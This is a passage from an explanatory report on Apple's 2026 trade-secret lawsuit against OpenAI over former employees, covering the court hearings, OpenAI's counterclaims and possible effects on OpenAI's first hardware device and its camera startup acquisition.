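This claim matters because Apple alleges that OpenAI used a secret to make something, while much of the complaint concerns how people obtained information. Apple doesn't name the product. The speaker reportedly has a metal body, so the claim could affect its finish, but that is an inference.

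Apple took much of its evidence from messages on laptops it had issued to staff. It concedes that it can see almost nothing of what happened inside OpenAI, so its account of how Liu got the files is much more specific than its account of what OpenAI did with them. OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations and say the lawsuit relies on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

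### Why hiring is lawful and taking files is not

OpenAI's statement in August that its work is "entirely new and different from anything at Apple" answers only part of the complaint, because a new type of speaker could still have a shell finished by Apple's process or circuit boards tested by Apple's methods. In an October filing, OpenAI said it had "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets". It also argued that Apple was presenting ordinary job interviews as theft to stop people from leaving, according to *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

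OpenAI has a strong legal position on hiring because California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in the state, according to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He said OpenAI would have a problem if employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. Similarly, under the federal Act, a court may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions it sets must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

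For example, an engineer who has spent ten years measuring lenses may use that skill for a new employer, but is not allowed to take the old employer's test results or recite a secret manufacturing recipe from memory. Many disputes fall between these cases, because people rarely separate what they know into general skill and company secrets.

OpenAI recently won a case over similar conduct, in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused it of hiring staff to obtain secrets, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI pointed to eight departures but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed an amended version in June, holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats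 X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

That reasoning helps OpenAI with the interview questions, but Apple's complaint goes further than xAI's. Apple accuses a senior OpenAI executive personally, says he asked for physical parts, and describes a supplier doing secret work for OpenAI. Lin's decisions also don't bind Edward Davila, the judge in Apple's case, although both sit in the same federal district.

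### From August to the October hearing

After suing, Apple sent OpenAI five demands and said it would ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial, if OpenAI did not meet them. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI agreed to stop any access to or use of Apple's confidential information, to halt any continuing disclosure and to preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on forensic inspections of devices and accounts, or on a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's information.

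Apple therefore asked for the injunction on 3 August. It also requested early access to documents and sworn testimony from Liu and Tan, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). To get a preliminary injunction, a company normally has to show that it will probably win the case and that waiting for trial would probably cause harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the burden on the other side and the public interest. OpenAI filed its response on 31 August, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026).

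On 13 October, Davila granted part of Apple's request for evidence. He set a faster schedule for a limited set of documents and allowed Apple to question three individuals and a representative of OpenAI and io, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He also called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The order did not decide whether Apple's allegations are true.

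At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was less receptive to an inspection of every device and storage system that might contain Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit inspections to a small number of people, and that OpenAI had only a few bad apples, not 400.

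OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continued (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*, 2026). It also agreed to make forensic copies of the devices of 14 employees, a number equal to about 3.5% of the 400 people who moved from Apple (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). A forensic copy reproduces everything on a device, often including traces of deleted files, so that any later change to the evidence can be detected.

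OpenAI's promise not to use the secrets is not an admission that it has them, although AppleInsider's headline suggests that OpenAI "seemingly admits" this. OpenAI had already made much the same promise before August. The main change was the copying, which went partway towards the inspections OpenAI had refused.

In late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

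### OpenAI's counterclaims

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI alleged that a man who had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to his personal accounts, including pictures of unreleased hardware, engineering data and information about suppliers. OpenAI also alleged that he had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

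OpenAI filed those counterclaims on 27 November. The man had worked at OpenAI for six months, and the company now suggests he may have joined to steal the documents. Its reason is the timing, which is weak evidence of a plan. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's information. In October, Apple said an investigation had found none of OpenAI's confidential information and asked for more details, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

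OpenAI also argues that Apple traps its own staff by encouraging them to work on personal devices and accounts, then making it hard to separate work files from private ones when they leave. If that is true, an Apple file in a former employee's account proves little about intent. But this practice would not explain deliberate downloads weeks after someone had left, which Apple alleges Liu made. Apple says its case concerns deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident.

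Another counterclaim accuses Apple of threatening suppliers that work for both companies. OpenAI has chosen several suppliers that Apple also uses, including Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. Losing Apple's orders would hurt a supplier far more than turning down a newcomer, so even mild pressure could work. But Apple denies trying to suppress competition, and it may lawfully hold suppliers to their confidentiality agreements.

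It is unclear whether Davila has issued the injunction. Apple said on 27 November that the court had "already" ordered OpenAI to stop using its confidential information, but Inquisitr's account of the same day still describes the injunction only as a request by Apple. Apple may mean that Davila turned OpenAI's October promise into a court order. If so, OpenAI could be held in contempt for breaking it, a more serious consequence than it would face for breaking a private promise.

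The outcome of OpenAI's motion to dismiss is also unclear. Defendants usually file counterclaims with their formal answer, after a motion to dismiss has failed, so the case has probably passed that stage. The Straits Times reported that Apple has also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence.

The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr, which uses AI tools to produce its articles from other outlets' reports. The companies may settle before then. JURIST notes that Apple settled a similar case against the chip startup Rivos after about two years.

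### What the case means for Glass Imaging

Apple's complaint does not mention Glass Imaging, Ziv Attar, Tom Bishop or any camera technology other than building security cameras. Apple gives power management, batteries, displays, sound and touch as examples of its secret component technologies. The omission is not surprising, because Apple sued before the purchase became public. The Straits Times and Claims Journal don't mention the startup in their accounts of later filings either, and there is no known allegation against the company or its founders.

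Bishop and Attar are also in a different position from the two defendants. Liu moved directly from Apple to OpenAI, and Tan helped found io in 2024. Bishop left Apple in 2018 and started Glass Imaging with Attar in 2019. Apple has since released or abandoned most of what it was planning then, and anyone can buy an old iPhone and study its Portrait Mode. Old plans become much less valuable over that time, but a former employee may still not be free to use a secret, because duties of confidentiality can last longer.

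There are also dated records of independent work outside Apple, from Attar's 2019 patent application to the 2026 small-pixel study. They would be useful evidence if anyone questioned where the technology came from.

A company that buys a startup can take on its founder's legal problems. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber over self-driving technology that a former Google engineer had allegedly taken. Uber had bought the engineer's startup the same year he left Google. The companies settled in 2018. Glass Imaging was sold about seven years after it was founded, and nobody is known to have accused its founders of taking anything.

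The case could still affect their work indirectly. An injunction would probably apply across OpenAI, but it would forbid only the use of Apple's secrets, so engineers using Glass Imaging's own methods could carry on. They might face stricter rules about what they may discuss with colleagues who came from Apple. A more serious risk is delay, because a camera cannot ship until the device around it does. If suppliers became reluctant to work with OpenAI, that could delay camera modules as well as speakers.

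### When the first device could arrive

In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company was on track to unveil its first device in the latter part of the year. In a February filing in the iyO case, Peter Welinder told the court that the device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027.

On 27 November, OpenAI still described its devices as in development. It is not known to have unveiled the speaker, set a release date or announced a delay by early December. An unveiling in 2026 would have to come within weeks. Missing that target would not necessarily delay sales, since companies often present a product shortly before selling it.

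| Event | Expected date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unveiling of the first device | Late 2026 | Lehane, January 2026 |
| First deliveries | March 2027 at the earliest | Welinder's court filing |
| Mass production of a phone | First half of 2027 | Kuo's estimate |
| Trial of Apple's case | 19 July 2027 | Inquisitr |
| Phone on sale | Late 2027 or 2028 | A Chinese report cited by Ofonagoro |

If the speaker went on sale in March, customers could have it more than four months before the trial, so the injunction is a more immediate legal risk to the launch than the jury's verdict. An order against using Apple's secrets would not stop sales of a product that doesn't use them. If the speaker's shell depended on the disputed metal finish, OpenAI would have to change it, which could take months if the factory needed new equipment and tests.

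The device also needs a name. In April the court in the iyO case barred OpenAI from using "io" for its hardware while that lawsuit continues, according to MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026). Changing a name is easier than changing a manufacturing process. But iyO has also added trade-secret claims against the defendants and Tan, so settling with Apple would not end OpenAI's legal disputes over hardware.

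The timetable leaves little room for Glass Imaging to influence the speaker's hardware. A source called the speaker's design final in July, and a new lens would need new tooling and testing. GlassAI could still improve pictures from the chosen camera, because training a network takes only one to two weeks per device. A lens designed together with its network is more likely to appear in the phone or another later product.
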